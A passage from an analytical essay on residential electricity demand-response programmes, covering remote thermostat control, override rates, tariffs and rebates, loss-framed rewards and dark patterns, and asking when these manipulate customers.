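| Average reduction during events | 5.3% | 4.8% | 26.3% |
| Reduction on event days when nobody opened the app | 2.0% | 2.0% | 21.8% |
| Reduction on event days when somebody did | 5.6% | 5.9% | 24.6% |
| Share of invited households that joined | 59% | 48% | 42% |
| Average reduction across all invited households | 2.8% | 3.7% | 13.7% |

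The second and third rows average separate estimates for each household, so they do not match the first row exactly.

The app group could turn off a water heater with two taps, yet these households did no better than people who had to walk to the switch. Making the action easier therefore seems to have mattered little. The harder part was probably noticing an event, remembering it and judging that a dollar or two was worth the trouble. Central control required none of this, and most of its effect came on days when nobody opened the app.

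The details of the trial count against the view that the utility simply exploited its customers' inattention. The central group had accepted a written offer and let an electrician install the equipment. For each event, these households received two notices reminding them that the utility would manage their devices and that they could decline. They could read a notice on the phone's screen without opening the app, so those who didn't open it may still have known about the event. These customers had handed a tedious job to someone else, much as people arrange for a bank to pay a regular bill. It is hard to find a fault in their deliberation that the utility relied on.

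The prospect of central control also did not put many people off. The difference in enrollment between the app and central groups was only marginally significant, and some households in both groups dropped out because the equipment could not be installed or they never answered the installer. But all the households owned their homes and had already signed up for the utility's app, so the trial provides little evidence of how tenants, or people who distrust their utility, would respond to the same offer.

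### Warmer afternoons in Ontario

A thermostat can also respond to prices without any event. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied a feature that the manufacturer Ecobee introduced in 2019. Most Ontario households pay more for electricity at certain hours. The feature cools the house before those hours and then lets it get warmer by raising the setpoint 1 to 4°F. Owners choose how far it may go on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 turns it off and the default is 4.

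The researchers randomly selected 1,319 households to receive an invitation by email or app, and compared them with 814 that received none. About 80% of the invited households accepted the software update. Many then failed to enter their electricity supplier or tariff type, which the feature needed, so it ran in only about 367 homes. None of the households knew about the experiment, though all had earlier agreed to share anonymised thermostat data with researchers.

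Between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, the feature raised setpoints by an average of 1.7°F. Air conditioners ran 7.3 fewer minutes an hour, which was an 88% cut because they ran little in late summer anyway. The researchers estimate that a household would save between C$20 and C$27 over a whole summer.

They also tried to measure how much comfort households lost in exchange for the saving. They took each household's July schedule as its preferred temperature, and recorded how far the indoor temperature was from it in hours when a sensor detected movement. On this measure the average gap widened by about a fifth to a quarter of a degree. All of the increase was in the third of households that were most often at home, with gaps of 0.4 to 1°F. For the other two-thirds, the feature mostly stopped the air conditioner from cooling an empty house.

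The method probably understates discomfort for some people. It counts an hour without detected movement as an hour without discomfort, so someone asleep in a room with no sensor would appear to be out. It could therefore miss people like the mother and baby in the Texas case, who woke up sweating from a nap.

On about 5% of the summer days in the sample, somebody overrode the thermostat setting by changing the temperature by hand during the expensive hours. The share was above 6% on days hotter than 80°F and 2.8% on days that stayed below 70°F. Blonz and colleagues interpret the low rate of overrides as a sign that customers accept a little discomfort in return for savings. However, their count includes households without automatic control, so it measures how often people adjust any thermostat on a summer afternoon rather than how often they reject automatic changes.

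### What a rare override means

A customer who leaves an adjustment alone may have accepted it, not noticed it, not known how to reverse it, or been out. A utility that sees only the number of overrides cannot tell these cases apart, but the studies contain some evidence on each.

Difficulty seems to be the weakest explanation for why people don't override, at least for thermostats. In the Ontario sample, 1,649 of the 2,133 households overrode theirs at least once, so most evidently knew how. Overrides also closely followed discomfort. Indoor temperature rose in the minutes before an override and fell afterwards, and the feature's effect on the setpoint disappeared in those hours. That people overrode their thermostats when they were hot is decent evidence that they could have done so on other days.

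The Canadian households withdrew only 4% of the devices involved in events, and 90% of those withdrawals were thermostats. Few people notice that a water heater has been off for three hours if the tank stays warm. Thermostats are also easier to override, because anyone can walk up to one, while a guest without the app would have to find the water heater's control box. Either could explain the figures, so a low override rate is less reassuring for devices that are hard to reach.

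Inattention is harder to dismiss. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed nine years of Ecobee data from 1,263 Californian households. They placed 63% in a group that used only the three factory schedules, Home, Sleep and Away. This group's temperature settings barely changed from year to year, even in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home all day. The researchers think these households accepted the thermostat's settings at installation and never went back to them. Their data cannot show whether the reason was a confusing interface, a lack of feedback or satisfaction with the settings.

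The Ontario settings show a similar pattern. Among 1,151 households that had installed the update, 72% kept their first position on the five-point scale for nearly six months, and the average stayed just below the default. A further 76 households eventually turned the setting down to 1, which disabled the feature. Of those who moved the scale, 55% chose more comfort and 45% more savings. If the default had been badly wrong for most people, the changes would presumably have run more heavily in one direction. The near-even split is therefore mild evidence of acceptance, though only among the minority attentive enough to change the setting.

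Méndez and colleagues recommend that manufacturers build grid-friendly schedules into the factory settings, and that utilities offer direct control on an opt-out basis with transparent enrolment, because campaigns are unlikely to reach the passive majority. This would almost certainly save more electricity. But, as with the Sacramento tariff, customers' failure to opt out would be weak evidence that they agreed. An opt-out programme would need some other evidence of consent, such as each customer's recorded answer to a question from the installer.

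The same paper recommends another small group, who set their thermostats to allow wide swings in temperature, as good candidates for automatic control because they carry a "low override risk". The recommendation is reasonable for these people, since their settings show that they tolerate heat. But choosing customers by low override risk would be dangerous as a general rule, because the risk is also low for people who never look at their thermostat and people who are too frail to get up and change it.

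Overrides are more common in some programmes than in Ontario. Méndez and colleagues cite earlier research in which overrides eliminated nearly half of the possible reduction from direct-control programmes. In that research, the size of the imposed change helped to predict when people intervened. The low Ontario figure therefore partly reflects a modest adjustment, and households that accept a change of 1.7°F might well reverse one of 5°F.

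### What the California alert changed

The heatwave of September 2022 suggests that automatic programmes have more effect when people have a reason to pay attention. Anderson and colleagues' data included 3,274 Californian homes in such programmes. Under the ordinary appeals, an event raised these homes' setpoints by an extra 0.36°F on average, far less than the few degrees that such programmes usually aim for, and the researchers attribute much of the shortfall to overrides. After the emergency phone alert, an event raised setpoints by 1.07°F, about three times as much. Participants were then 5% less likely than usual to put their thermostats on hold during the evening peak, compared with 1.5% less likely under the ordinary appeals.

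Customers overrode the adjustment less often after a loud public alert that the grid might fail that evening. If the programme had depended on customers not noticing, the alert should have produced more overrides. The drop is what one would expect from an influence that reveals a reason.

The researchers identified participants by whether their thermostats had ever received an event, and seem to have counted all of them as taking part whenever the grid operator called one. If utilities adjusted more of these thermostats after the alert, the average would have risen even without a change in behaviour, although the fall in holds supports the researchers' reading. The alert also mentioned the shortage but not people's thermostats, so the study did not test full disclosure, which would have included telling people that the utility had raised their setpoint and how to undo it.

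A utility could run that test cheaply during an ordinary event. It would choose half of the participating homes at random and message them as the event began: "We have raised your thermostat by 3 degrees until 8 p.m. Tap here to undo this." If these homes overrode the change about as often as the others, most customers who left the setting alone had probably accepted it. If they overrode it twice as often, some of the reduction had depended on people not knowing. Staff may be reluctant to find out, since the result could lower the capacity that the utility reports, but a programme that fails once customers are plainly told what it is doing is taking advantage of their ignorance.

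### When customers cannot override

In August 2022 Xcel Energy, a utility in Colorado, adjusted enrolled customers' thermostats during a demand-response event and did not let them change the settings back. Most defences of remote control rely on customers being able to override it.

Locking a customer out of her thermostat does not itself fit any of the accounts of manipulation well. The lockout does not trick her, and it leaves her no decision for anyone to influence. Her complaint is that the utility has compelled her. The utility can reply that she agreed to this when she joined the program. Contracts often commit people to things they later want to escape, and holding someone to a binding commitment she freely accepted is not coercion.

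Whether that reply succeeds depends on what she was told. If the offer said plainly that she would not be able to override on certain days, and she took the payment on those terms, the utility kept its bargain. The reply is much weaker if this appeared only deep in the terms. A customer who has overridden earlier events without trouble will reasonably expect to be able to do so again, and a clause she never read does not change what she believed she had accepted. If the utility knew customers believed they could still override, and relied on that belief to recruit them, it manipulated them when they signed up, months before the hot afternoon in question.

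There is a reasonable public-interest argument for removing the override. Liddell and colleagues note that overrides make it uncertain how much load a programme will shed, and a grid operator who is short of power needs to know. Households cannot override a blackout, which stops the air conditioning in every house on the line, including those of people who never joined the programme. A few hours at a higher temperature in enrolled homes may therefore do much less harm.

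However, a utility cannot see who is in the house. An override lets a household refuse a change when someone is ill or a newborn has come home, without having to explain why. A utility that removes the override makes that decision without the information it needs, and a mistake in extreme heat can injure someone. The California results also suggest that lockouts are least needed in the emergencies that best justify them, because participants who hear about a real shortage override less. This is only a tendency, and a utility facing imminent blackouts might still want the remaining few hundred kilowatts from each thousand homes. The evidence does not show how many Californians kept overriding after the alert.

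A reasonable compromise would be to offer customers two contracts. They could join on the usual terms and always keep the override, or accept a binding adjustment in declared emergencies for a higher payment. The binding contract would state a maximum temperature, limit the hours and provide a telephone line that releases the thermostat at once if someone's health is at risk. The utility would then know how much of its capacity was certain, and customers who disliked lockouts could avoid them. Low uptake of the binding contract would be awkward for the utility, but it would also show that customers had not understood a programme that included a lockout in its standard terms.

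### Changes too small to notice

Some thermostat features change the household's own schedule gradually, in steps too small for anyone to feel. Suppose a thermostat set to 74°F raises its daytime cooling target by a tenth of a degree each day. After twenty days the target is 76°F. No afternoon has been noticeably less comfortable than the one before, so nobody has had an occasion to object.

Raising the temperature setting slowly makes sense because people adapt to warmer rooms. Many who would dislike a sudden two-degree increase might be comfortable at 76°F three weeks later. If so, the small steps spare them discomfort on the way to a setting that suits them and lowers their bill. Unlike most events, this kind of change mainly benefits the household that makes it.

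The steps can also serve to keep each change too small for customers to notice and refuse. The schedule can be exactly the same as one meant to help customers adapt, but the result differs if the customer finds out. Someone who has adapted will keep the new setting. Someone who merely failed to notice may be annoyed and restore the old one, so the saving lasted only while she was unaware of the change. That meets Strudler's test for hidden influence. Although the feature acts on a device, it also keeps her from making a decision she would otherwise have made.

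Rare overrides are even weaker evidence when the shift is gradual, because it is designed so that people don't feel a change, as they can during an event. A gradual shift also removes the usual baseline for measuring discomfort. Blonz and colleagues could estimate discomfort because they had a July schedule that recorded what each household preferred before the feature began. Once software has been rewriting the schedule for a month, it no longer records the household's preference. A company that measured comfort against it would find almost no discomfort, however far the temperature had drifted.

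A company also cannot count on customers to correct their settings later. Californians' setpoints stayed about 0.4°F higher for almost two weeks after the ten days of Flex Alerts ended. Anderson and colleagues suspect inattention, since indoor temperatures had returned to normal. The households in Méndez and colleagues' largest group went years without revising their schedules, so a two-degree drift in homes like these could easily become permanent.

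Agreement in advance would remove most of the objection. A customer who knowingly asks for gradual changes, as a smoker might ask a friend to hand over one fewer cigarette each day, cannot object that she didn't notice each step. To agree knowingly, she needs to know the final temperature as well as the size of the steps, because "small adjustments" could mean a total drift of half a degree or five degrees. At the end of the twenty days, the thermostat could display both 74°F and 76°F and prompt her to choose which to keep.

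## Prices, rewards and penalties

A utility can also change what it costs to run a household's devices instead of controlling them. The Sacramento trial tested a time-of-use tariff, which charges higher prices at fixed hours, and critical-peak pricing, which charges a much higher price only during events. A peak-time rebate leaves the ordinary price unchanged and pays households for each kilowatt-hour their use falls below their baseline during an event.

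### One bill on four tariffs

An example household uses 650 kWh in a summer month, 100 kWh of it between 5 and 8 p.m. on weekdays, including 25 kWh during five three-hour events. At the invented prices below, it pays $130 on every tariff if it doesn't change how much electricity it uses or when.

| Tariff | Price per kWh | Changes nothing | Uses 1 kWh less in each event | Uses 2 kWh more in each event |
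|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 cents | $130.00 | $129.00 | $132.00 |
| Time-of-use | 42 cents on weekdays from 5 to 8 p.m., otherwise 16 cents | $130.00 | $127.90 | $134.20 |
| Critical-peak | $1.20 in events, otherwise 16 cents | $130.00 | $124.00 | $142.00 |
| Peak-time rebate | 20 cents, with $1.00 back per kWh below the baseline | $130.00 | $124.00 | $132.00 |

Saving a kilowatt-hour during an event is worth $1.20 under either the critical-peak price or the rebate. A household that needs more power than usual, perhaps because someone is ill, pays $10 more under the critical-peak price than under the flat tariff, but nothing extra under the rebate. *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021) describes a Japanese trial in the summer of 2020 in which the reward also never fell below zero, however much a household used.

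A dollar per kilowatt-hour is the rate in Portland General Electric's *How are Peak Time Rebates calculated?*, which gives this formula:

rebate = (typical use + weather adjustment − use during the event) × $1.00

Suppose the household typically uses 4.2 kWh in those three hours and the heat adds 0.8. Its baseline is 5 kWh, so it earns $1 if it uses 4. If visitors had pushed up its typical use and the formula gave 6 kWh, the household would earn $1 per event without cutting back, or $5 over the five events. If it had been away and the formula gave 4 kWh, it would earn no rebate for cutting back to 4. Over five warm evenings, it would save only $1, from buying less electricity at the ordinary price.

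Errors of this size are common. *Reinventing Residential Demand Response* (Gillan, Zhou and Balandat, 2021) evaluated a trial by the Californian start-up OhmConnect. The paper tested the state grid operator's standard baseline on hours without an event. On weekdays, this baseline averages the ten most recent business days and adjusts for use earlier the same day. Its errors had a standard deviation of about 0.5 kWh, four times the average household's real reduction of 0.12 kWh in a one-hour event. A machine-learning model lowered the standard deviation to 0.34 kWh, still nearly three times the reduction.

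The errors don't cancel out when a rebate cannot go below zero. If they follow a bell curve centred on the true value, a household that does nothing will on average collect a rebate for about 0.2 kWh in each one-hour event. A household that makes the average cut will collect a rebate for about 0.27 kWh, so it would have received roughly three-quarters of its reward without cutting its use.

A mistaken baseline is not manipulation in itself, but the risk of manipulation grows when someone can adjust the formula. Oracle's *Baseline and Rebate Calculations for Peak Time Rebates* describes software that calculates each customer's savings and rebate using settings the utility can change. A setting that lowered every baseline slightly would reduce rebates, and no household could detect this from its own bill. To check for it, an auditor would need a record of the settings and the reason for each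 change.

### Why a stated price usually counts as an incentive

A critical-peak price changes people's electricity use only if they know about it. A customer who knows the price is $1.20 per kWh can work out that running a 3 kW air conditioner for another hour will cost $3.60, and decide whether the comfort is worth it. She may resent the choice, but the price can influence her without confusing her. If the price follows the cost of supply, she also learns that electricity is expensive to supply at that hour.

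In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018) compared prices with moral appeals among 691 households near Kyoto. They randomly assigned 154 households to receive appeals, 384 to pay critical-peak prices and 153 to a control group. Every household had a display showing its electricity use. At 4 p.m. the day before an event, the appeal group received a message asking them to reduce their use at certain hours. The price group received a similar message that also gave the price, which was 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of the usual 25. There were 15 event days in the summer of 2012 and 21 the following winter.

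| Reduction in peak-hour use, compared with the control group | Appeal | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First three summer events | 8% | 17% |
| Last three summer events | About zero | 12% |
| First three winter events | 8% | 17% |
| Last three winter events | About 1% (not statistically significant) | 15% |
| Three months after the winter events | None | 8.5% |

Households responded less to the appeals as they were repeated, as they did to California's ordinary Flex Alerts. After a break of about three months, the appeals worked as well as they had at the start, but the effect wore off again. Averaged over each season, they cut peak use by about 3%. The declining response supports Anderson and colleagues' advice to save emergency alerts for critical conditions.

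The effect of prices faded much less, and customers responded somewhat more to higher ones. In summer, use fell by 14% at 65 cents and by 17% at 105 cents. The price group also kept using less after ordinary prices returned. Its members reported more efficient habits with air conditioners, heaters and washing machines, while the appeal group reported no clear change. People who had only felt pressured would probably have gone back to their old habits, so the lasting change is mild evidence that the price group was content with the new ones. However, the households were volunteers from more than 40,000 that the researchers had invited, and each received about $240 for taking part.

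Ito and colleagues estimate that prices bring larger overall benefits than appeals. Their calculation assumes that people who respond to an appeal enjoy doing so, but they note that this is false if people respond under social pressure.

In the OhmConnect trial, households were asked to cut their use about 25 times in 90 days, with roughly an hour's notice and a reward that varied at random from 5 cents to $3 per kilowatt-hour. They cut use by about 12% for 5 cents and 14% for $3. At 5 cents, the average cut earned less than a cent. Gillan and colleagues suggest that people may ignore the amount, or may make a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to switch off the air conditioner. The message may also have worked mainly as a reminder. Prices are usually defended on the grounds that customers weigh them, but that defence is weak for a reward whose size customers ignore.

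In a later phase of the trial, an environmental message without a reward cut use by about 4%, while a reward of $1 per kilowatt-hour cut it by 8%. Adding the message to the reward did not cut use further. One version of the message told people that saving energy "could keep a dirty power plant turned off". Wholesale prices during the trial's events averaged only about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to their normal level, so probably few such plants were about to start. Price is only a rough guide to which plants are running, but a company that makes this claim should check whether it is true.

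### When the likely bill is hard to see

On the critical-peak tariff in the first table, electricity costs 16 cents instead of 20 for 98% of the month. An advertisement could truthfully offer "a fifth off, 98% of the time". Many readers would expect a bill of about $104, but a household that changed nothing would still pay $130.

Tariffs can be complicated for good reason, because the cost of supply varies, but customers need help to understand them. *Timing is Everything*, a 2026 paper by Fredman and Tight of Oracle, notes that a kilowatt-hour can cost two to five times as much at one hour as at another, and that most customers don't know accurately how their peak use affects their bill. In earlier work, Ito found that Californians who learned their prices only from monthly bills responded to the average price, whereas the Japanese households, which had a display and a text message, responded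 to the hourly price.

A utility with hourly readings can calculate each household's bill under the old and new tariffs, as Fowlie and colleagues did in Sacramento. If the utility advertises the 98% but withholds that comparison to avoid putting people off, it is relying on a misunderstanding. This would count as manipulation on most accounts, even though the advertisement is true.

### "Earning rewards" or "saving money"

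The vendor Uplight showed 80 homeowners a page inviting them to join a thermostat programme. Sixty of them expected their energy bills to fall, although the page had not mentioned bill savings. Korb writes in *Earning Rewards, Not Saving Money* that customers usually receive prepaid cards or gift cards instead of lower bills. She advises utilities to replace "savings" with "rewards", to call the scheme an "Energy Rewards Program", and to explain early on how the rewards arrive.

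This mostly corrects a false expectation about the bill. On the flat tariff in the first table, cutting a kilowatt-hour in each of five events saves only a dollar, and extra cooling afterwards would cancel part of that. A customer who joined for a lower bill would be disappointed, and the word "savings" would have helped mislead her.

But "rewards" can mislead too. Many people know the word from shops and airlines, which reward them for purchases they would have made anyway. Here the company pays the household to give up some comfort and control. Korb reports that people found the word enticing. That is a reason to use it, but it doesn't show that they understood the programme better. Only 21 of the 80 chose the recommended name. Her suggestion that the new wording will reduce false hopes about bills is a hypothesis, and the trial she proposes would measure enrolments, not understanding.

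Korb's advice to call time-varying tariffs rewards programmes too is harder to defend. A customer in a rebate programme cannot lose money by using more during events, but one on a critical-peak tariff can. In the first table, the household that needed more power paid $142 on that tariff. Calling it a rewards programme creates a more serious false expectation than the one Korb wanted to correct. A utility could avoid both by writing: "We will send you a $25 gift card each summer if you let us raise your thermostat by up to 4 degrees on up to 15 afternoons. Your bill will probably stay about the same."

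### Rewards that start in the customer's account

People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. An app can use this by crediting a reward at the start and taking it away from customers who fall short. *The Power of Framing Loss Aversion and Energy Consumption* (Kirchler, 2025) describes the design of a four-week trial that tested this method in Austria in July 2025. Each household had a personal target based on its previous eight weeks. Households in one group started with no points and could earn up to ten a week, one for each half percentage point by which they beat their target. Households in another group started with 40 points and lost up to ten a week for falling short. A control group received the same feedback without points.

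*Loss Aversion and Energy Conservation*, by Kirchler and Gottweis, reports results for 1,233 households, including one group that could earn points and another that could lose them. Both groups had the same incentive. A household that beat its target by 3% every week would finish with 24 points, whether it earned six a week or lost four a week. The group that could lose points cut its weekly electricity use by 7.7%. The group that could earn them made a smaller cut, which was not statistically significant. This does not prove that the two groups differed from each other, and the study covered only four summer weeks, so it is not possible to tell whether the effect lasts.

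Other evidence is mixed. Ghesla, Grieder and colleagues (2019) found that a non-monetary incentive framed as a possible loss to the environment cut households' monthly use by 5%. Fredman and Tight ran a much larger test, with 313,417 Californian customers on time-of-use tariffs. Some reports told customers how many dollars a year they could save by matching their efficient neighbours' peak use. This message produced no significant extra saving at the peak, partly because the software's rules seldom triggered it. The researchers call the message loss-framed, but its wording, "could be saved", describes a gain.

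Ordinary tariffs may also benefit from loss aversion. *Loss Aversion and Time-Differentiated Electricity Pricing* (2015) reports that households on a tariff with peak prices cut their peak use more for several weeks after an unexpectedly high cost. An unusual number also paid about what the flat tariff would have cost them, as if they were trying not to pay more than that. So an open price can work partly through loss aversion, and not only by giving people a reason to weigh. The objection to the Austrian method is that it adds no reason at all, since the rewards were the same in both groups.

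On Noggle's 2025 account, giving households 40 points that they can lose is manipulative if it works because people mistake a conditional balance for something they already own. Households could see their points, and nobody lied to them. They also expected to end up with more points than the other group did, so the opening balance may have led them to aim higher. Researchers could help settle the question by telling households, "You start with 40 points because people try harder to keep things than to earn them." If the effect survived, the method would resemble setting one's own watch five minutes fast, which can work even though the person knows about it. Taking back money is worse than taking back points, because a household that sees a $10 credit on its June bill may have spent it by July.

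### Lotteries and streaks

The points in the Austrian trial were lottery tickets. The prizes totalled €3,000, an average of about €4 per household. People often give small chances too much weight, so a company may get more effort from a prize draw than from the same money shared out evenly. The trial doesn't show this effect, because the group that earned tickets did not clearly reduce its electricity use.

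A lottery with published odds is not manipulative merely because most people lose, since many people enjoy a raffle knowing they are unlikely to win. But if customers join to "win up to €3,000" and would refuse an offer "worth about €4 on average", the company is relying on their misjudgment of the odds. It could easily test for this by showing both figures to a random half of customers and comparing sign-up rates.

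Breaking a streak can cost a household much more than it seems. Suppose an app pays $1 per event and doubles this to $2 once a household has taken part in ten events in a row. If the household then misses one, it loses $2 that evening and another $10 over the next ten events, which pay only $1 each. A family that turns the air conditioner back on for a sick child would lose $12, even though the grid needs that evening's reduction no more than any other.

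If the app explains this clearly, it is an incentive, though a badly designed one, because it puts the most pressure on households with a good reason to refuse. It discourages people from using the override, just as extra steps in the app would. A streak with no money attached, such as a flame icon that goes out, relies on people's reluctance to lose something that has no other value. Some people like having a record to protect, and a company that wanted to help them could let households pause or hide a streak. A company that removed those options because they lowered participation would be profiting from people who wished they could stop caring about the streak.

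### Paying willing households less

OhmConnect also tested offers based on each household's predicted response. After 90 days, a machine-learning model estimated how much each household had cut its use in past events. In a randomly chosen group, the company then offered the most responsive households 5, 25 or 50 cents per kilowatt-hour and the least responsive $1 or $3. A comparison group continued to receive all five rewards at random.

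The targeting cut average payouts by 49%, from 6.3 cents per event to 3.2, and payouts to the most responsive households by 72%, from 8.7 cents to 2.4. Measured electricity savings were about a fifth smaller, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 100 events a year, such a scheme would save a company with 100,000 customers about $300,000. The customers who cut their use the most would earn the least per kilowatt-hour saved.

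Each offer was honest and the amounts were tiny, and a household could say no. This makes it hard to find a fault in the customer's deliberation. The complaint is mainly about fairness, because people were paid different amounts for doing the same thing when one was predicted to do it for less. But the scheme probably depends on households not knowing how rewards are set. A household that learned it could get $3 by ignoring a few events would have a good reason to ignore them, and one that learned why its reward had shrunk might leave. If manipulation is hidden influence, the way the company selects offers counts against it, even though the offers are plain.

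What the model has detected about a household also matters. A household may respond strongly because it has a large air conditioner and doesn't much mind a warmer room, in which case a low payment may still suit it. It may also respond because its members are conscientious or don't notice how little they are earning. The two responses look the same in kilowatt-hours. Rather than using its predictions to set each household's rate, a company could use them to decide whom to call on and pay everyone the same. Laws on personalised pricing mostly require companies to disclose it, which would help here only if customers could also see the rate that others received.

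### Households that cannot shift or cannot refuse

Some households can hardly change their electricity use. A person may depend on an electric breathing machine, or work nights and have to cook at six, or live in a small flat that already uses very little. A critical-peak price gives these people a reason to cut back that they cannot act on. If their bills rise, the cost is unfairly distributed, but nobody has manipulated them, because the price did not distort any decision. Full disclosure does not solve the problem, since a man who understands the tariff perfectly still has to run his breathing machine.

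Rebates avoid this penalty but still pay some households more than others. In the OhmConnect trial, the quarter of households that used the most electricity gained an average of $6.13 over 90 days, while the quarter that used the least gained $2.66. Households with automated devices gained $7.28 and those without them gained $1.96. Gillan and colleagues estimate that a smart thermostat bought at full price would take about eleven years to pay for itself even if every event fell at the most expensive hours, so poorer households are unlikely to catch up by buying one.

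The trials provide little evidence about the people with the least flexibility. Fredman and Tight excluded customers on medical rates, and the Sacramento researchers excluded households in medical assistance programmes. Lower-income households tended to respond more to the Canadian rewards but less to the Sacramento prices. A utility should therefore check its own customers' bills by income and medical need before concluding that a tariff is fair on average.

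A family behind on its bills can cut its electricity use but may be unable to refuse money for doing so. Suppose a utility offers $5 to households that leave the air conditioning off for an evening. A well-off family declines, while the family behind on its bills accepts and sleeps badly. Its reasoning may be sound, since $5 matters to it and the offer gave it a new option. On Noggle's 2025 account this is not manipulation, and it is not coercion either unless the utility threatens to make the family worse off for refusing. The offer still puts pressure on the family, and the burden falls on the people with the least money.

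The judgment changes if the utility uses payment records to send the offer only to families in arrears, because it expects them to accept a low price. On Rudinow's account this is manipulative, since the utility is exploiting a weakness that it expects will leave them unable to resist. Even without that targeting, some evenings are too hot for any payment to make the offer acceptable. A utility can set a maximum indoor temperature for paid events, exempt customers with medical needs without reducing their income from the programme, and offer every household the same rate. Families in arrears would then earn as much as richer families for the same effort, and no family could earn more by letting its home become dangerously hot.

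## Dark patterns in energy programmes

A utility can offer a fair reward but design its app or website so that the reward is awkward to claim or the programme is hard to leave. Interface researchers call these dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, often against their interest.

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for "tricks used in websites and apps" that make people do things they did not mean to, such as buying or signing up for something. He listed twelve types. A "roach motel" is easy to get into but hard to get out of. "Confirmshaming" words a refusal so that people feel guilty choosing it, as in "No thanks, I prefer to waste energy". Brignull now writes "deceptive" instead of "dark", and *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) attributes the change to a wish to avoid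 language with negative associations. Many researchers have kept the older word because some of these designs pressure people without deceiving them.

### What makes a design dark

Confirmshaming itself shows the difficulty, since it is on Brignull's list of tricks but hides nothing. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) found similar mismatches across the field when they compared 19 definitions for *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*. Ten definitions mentioned neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user, and eight left out the designer's role. The researchers concluded that dark patterns resemble one another without sharing a single feature, and they described them by six attributes:

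- **Asymmetric:** one choice takes more effort than another.
- **Restrictive:** the design removes choices that users should have.
- **Disparate treatment:** the design puts one group of users at a disadvantage.
- **Covert:** users cannot see how the design influences them.
- **Deceptive:** the design gives users false beliefs, by what it states or by what it omits.
- **Information hiding:** the design obscures or delays facts that users need.

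A design needs only one of these attributes to qualify, so deception is sufficient but not necessary.

*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) combines ten taxonomies by academics, regulators and Brignull. The researchers traced who had first named each pattern and merged the duplicates, reducing more than 240 entries to 65 types on three levels. The top level has five broad strategies: obstruction, sneaking, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. The middle level defines each pattern by the reasonable expectation it violates. A roach motel, for example, violates the expectation that an action will be as easy to reverse as it was to take. The lowest level describes particular screens, such as a fake countdown. The paper defines a design as dark if it impairs autonomous and informed choice, whatever the designer intended.

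The OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022), a report for the consumer authorities of mostly wealthy countries, also makes impaired choice central. It adds that the practice is likely to harm consumers, though the harm may be impossible to measure. Four of its seven categories match strategies in the list by Gray and colleagues, and the others are nagging, social proof (showing what other people do) and urgency.

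Suppose a thermostat app shows a large green button, "Keep saving", above a small grey link, "End event". A customer who taps the link is asked, "Leave your neighbours to carry the load?" Gray and colleagues would classify the grey link as interface interference and the question as social engineering. The OECD puts both under interface interference, and Mathur and colleagues would call both asymmetric. All three would flag the screen, but a definition that required deception would not cover it, because everything on it could be true.

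### From sign-up to leaving

The table lists practices in the order a customer would encounter them in a programme. "Documented" means that someone has reported the practice in a programme that controls home devices. The entries marked "possible" are hypothetical examples based on patterns known from other industries.

| Step | Pattern | How it looks in an energy programme | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
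| Sign-up | Hidden information | A prize or free thermostat fills the page, and the terms mention remote control | Documented |
| Sign-up | Price comparison prevention | Two plans have the same name and different prices | Documented in electricity sales |
| Event notice | Hidden information | The thermostat changes without warning | Documented in customers' complaints |
| Event notice | False urgency | The app counts down to an "emergency" on an evening when power is merely expensive | Possible |
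| Override | Added steps | The button that ends the event is three screens down | Possible |
| Override | Restricted choice | The customer cannot end the event at all | Documented in Colorado |
| Reward | Obstruction | Customers cannot cash in points until they reach a high minimum, and the points expire first | Possible |
| Leaving | Roach motel | The website explains joining step by step and mentions leaving in one line of the terms | Documented |
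| Leaving | Confirmshaming | The last screen asks why the customer has stopped caring about blackouts | Possible |

**Sign-up.** The Texas sweepstakes is the clearest example of a programme that recruited people who did not understand what they had joined. Similar problems are common in ordinary electricity sales. Norway's consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet (2023), asked the electricity supplier Tibber to state in its marketing that it checked customers' credit and could turn them away, and to explain what happened if a household used more than 50,000 kWh a year. doi.dk's *Every fifth electricity contract fails in a test* (2026) reports that one in five of 96 Danish contracts failed a consumer council's test, largely because of hidden surcharges.

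The Australian consumer group CHOICE collected almost 400 energy bills in 2025. In 64 cases, the retailer told the customer to switch to a cheaper plan with the same name as their current one. Switching would have saved an average of $171 a year. The group's supporters sent in the bills for a formal complaint, so they don't show how common the practice is. But a household that cannot tell two flat-rate plans apart will find it even harder to judge a tariff with three prices.

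**Event notice.** According to E Source, many participants in air-conditioning programmes complain that they never got a warning before an event. This could be neglect. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) uses "anti-pattern" for design that does harm through oversight, and "dark pattern" for design that misleads people or plays on their emotions to steer them. An auditor can often tell which it is from the company's own tests. If the company tried sending notices, saw overrides rise and stopped sending them, the omission was deliberate.

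False urgency is a well-known dark pattern in online shops. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) crawled about 11,000 shopping sites and found that more than 40% of the countdown timers either reset when they ran out or expired without changing the offer. An energy event begins and ends at fixed times, so a countdown to it can be honest, though it may be misleading to call the event an "emergency".

*A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) added ten types to the list by Gray and colleagues, including one called "Cannot Redeem". An app that rewards users with points could easily create this pattern by accident, for example by setting the same minimum payout for all homes. A large house might reach the minimum in one summer, while a small flat might take three years.

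Collin Smith, who works for the aggregator Leap, compared how customers join and leave a thermostat programme run by Southern California Edison. The utility gave step-by-step instructions for joining with each brand of thermostat. For leaving, it had one line on its terms and conditions page, telling customers to contact their device's provider. Many regulators bar households from joining two demand response programmes at once, so a customer who cannot leave one cannot join another. Smith writes that over three years more than 8,000 Californians who had signed up with Leap could not take part because they did not know how to cancel the other programme or gave up trying.

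Leap competes with the utilities for these customers, and Smith was arguing for easier cancellation, so the figure warrants some caution. It also includes people held up by the ban on double enrolment who might have forgotten they had joined a programme. Even so, the website he describes is a roach motel as Gray and colleagues define it, whether or not Southern California Edison meant to trap anyone.

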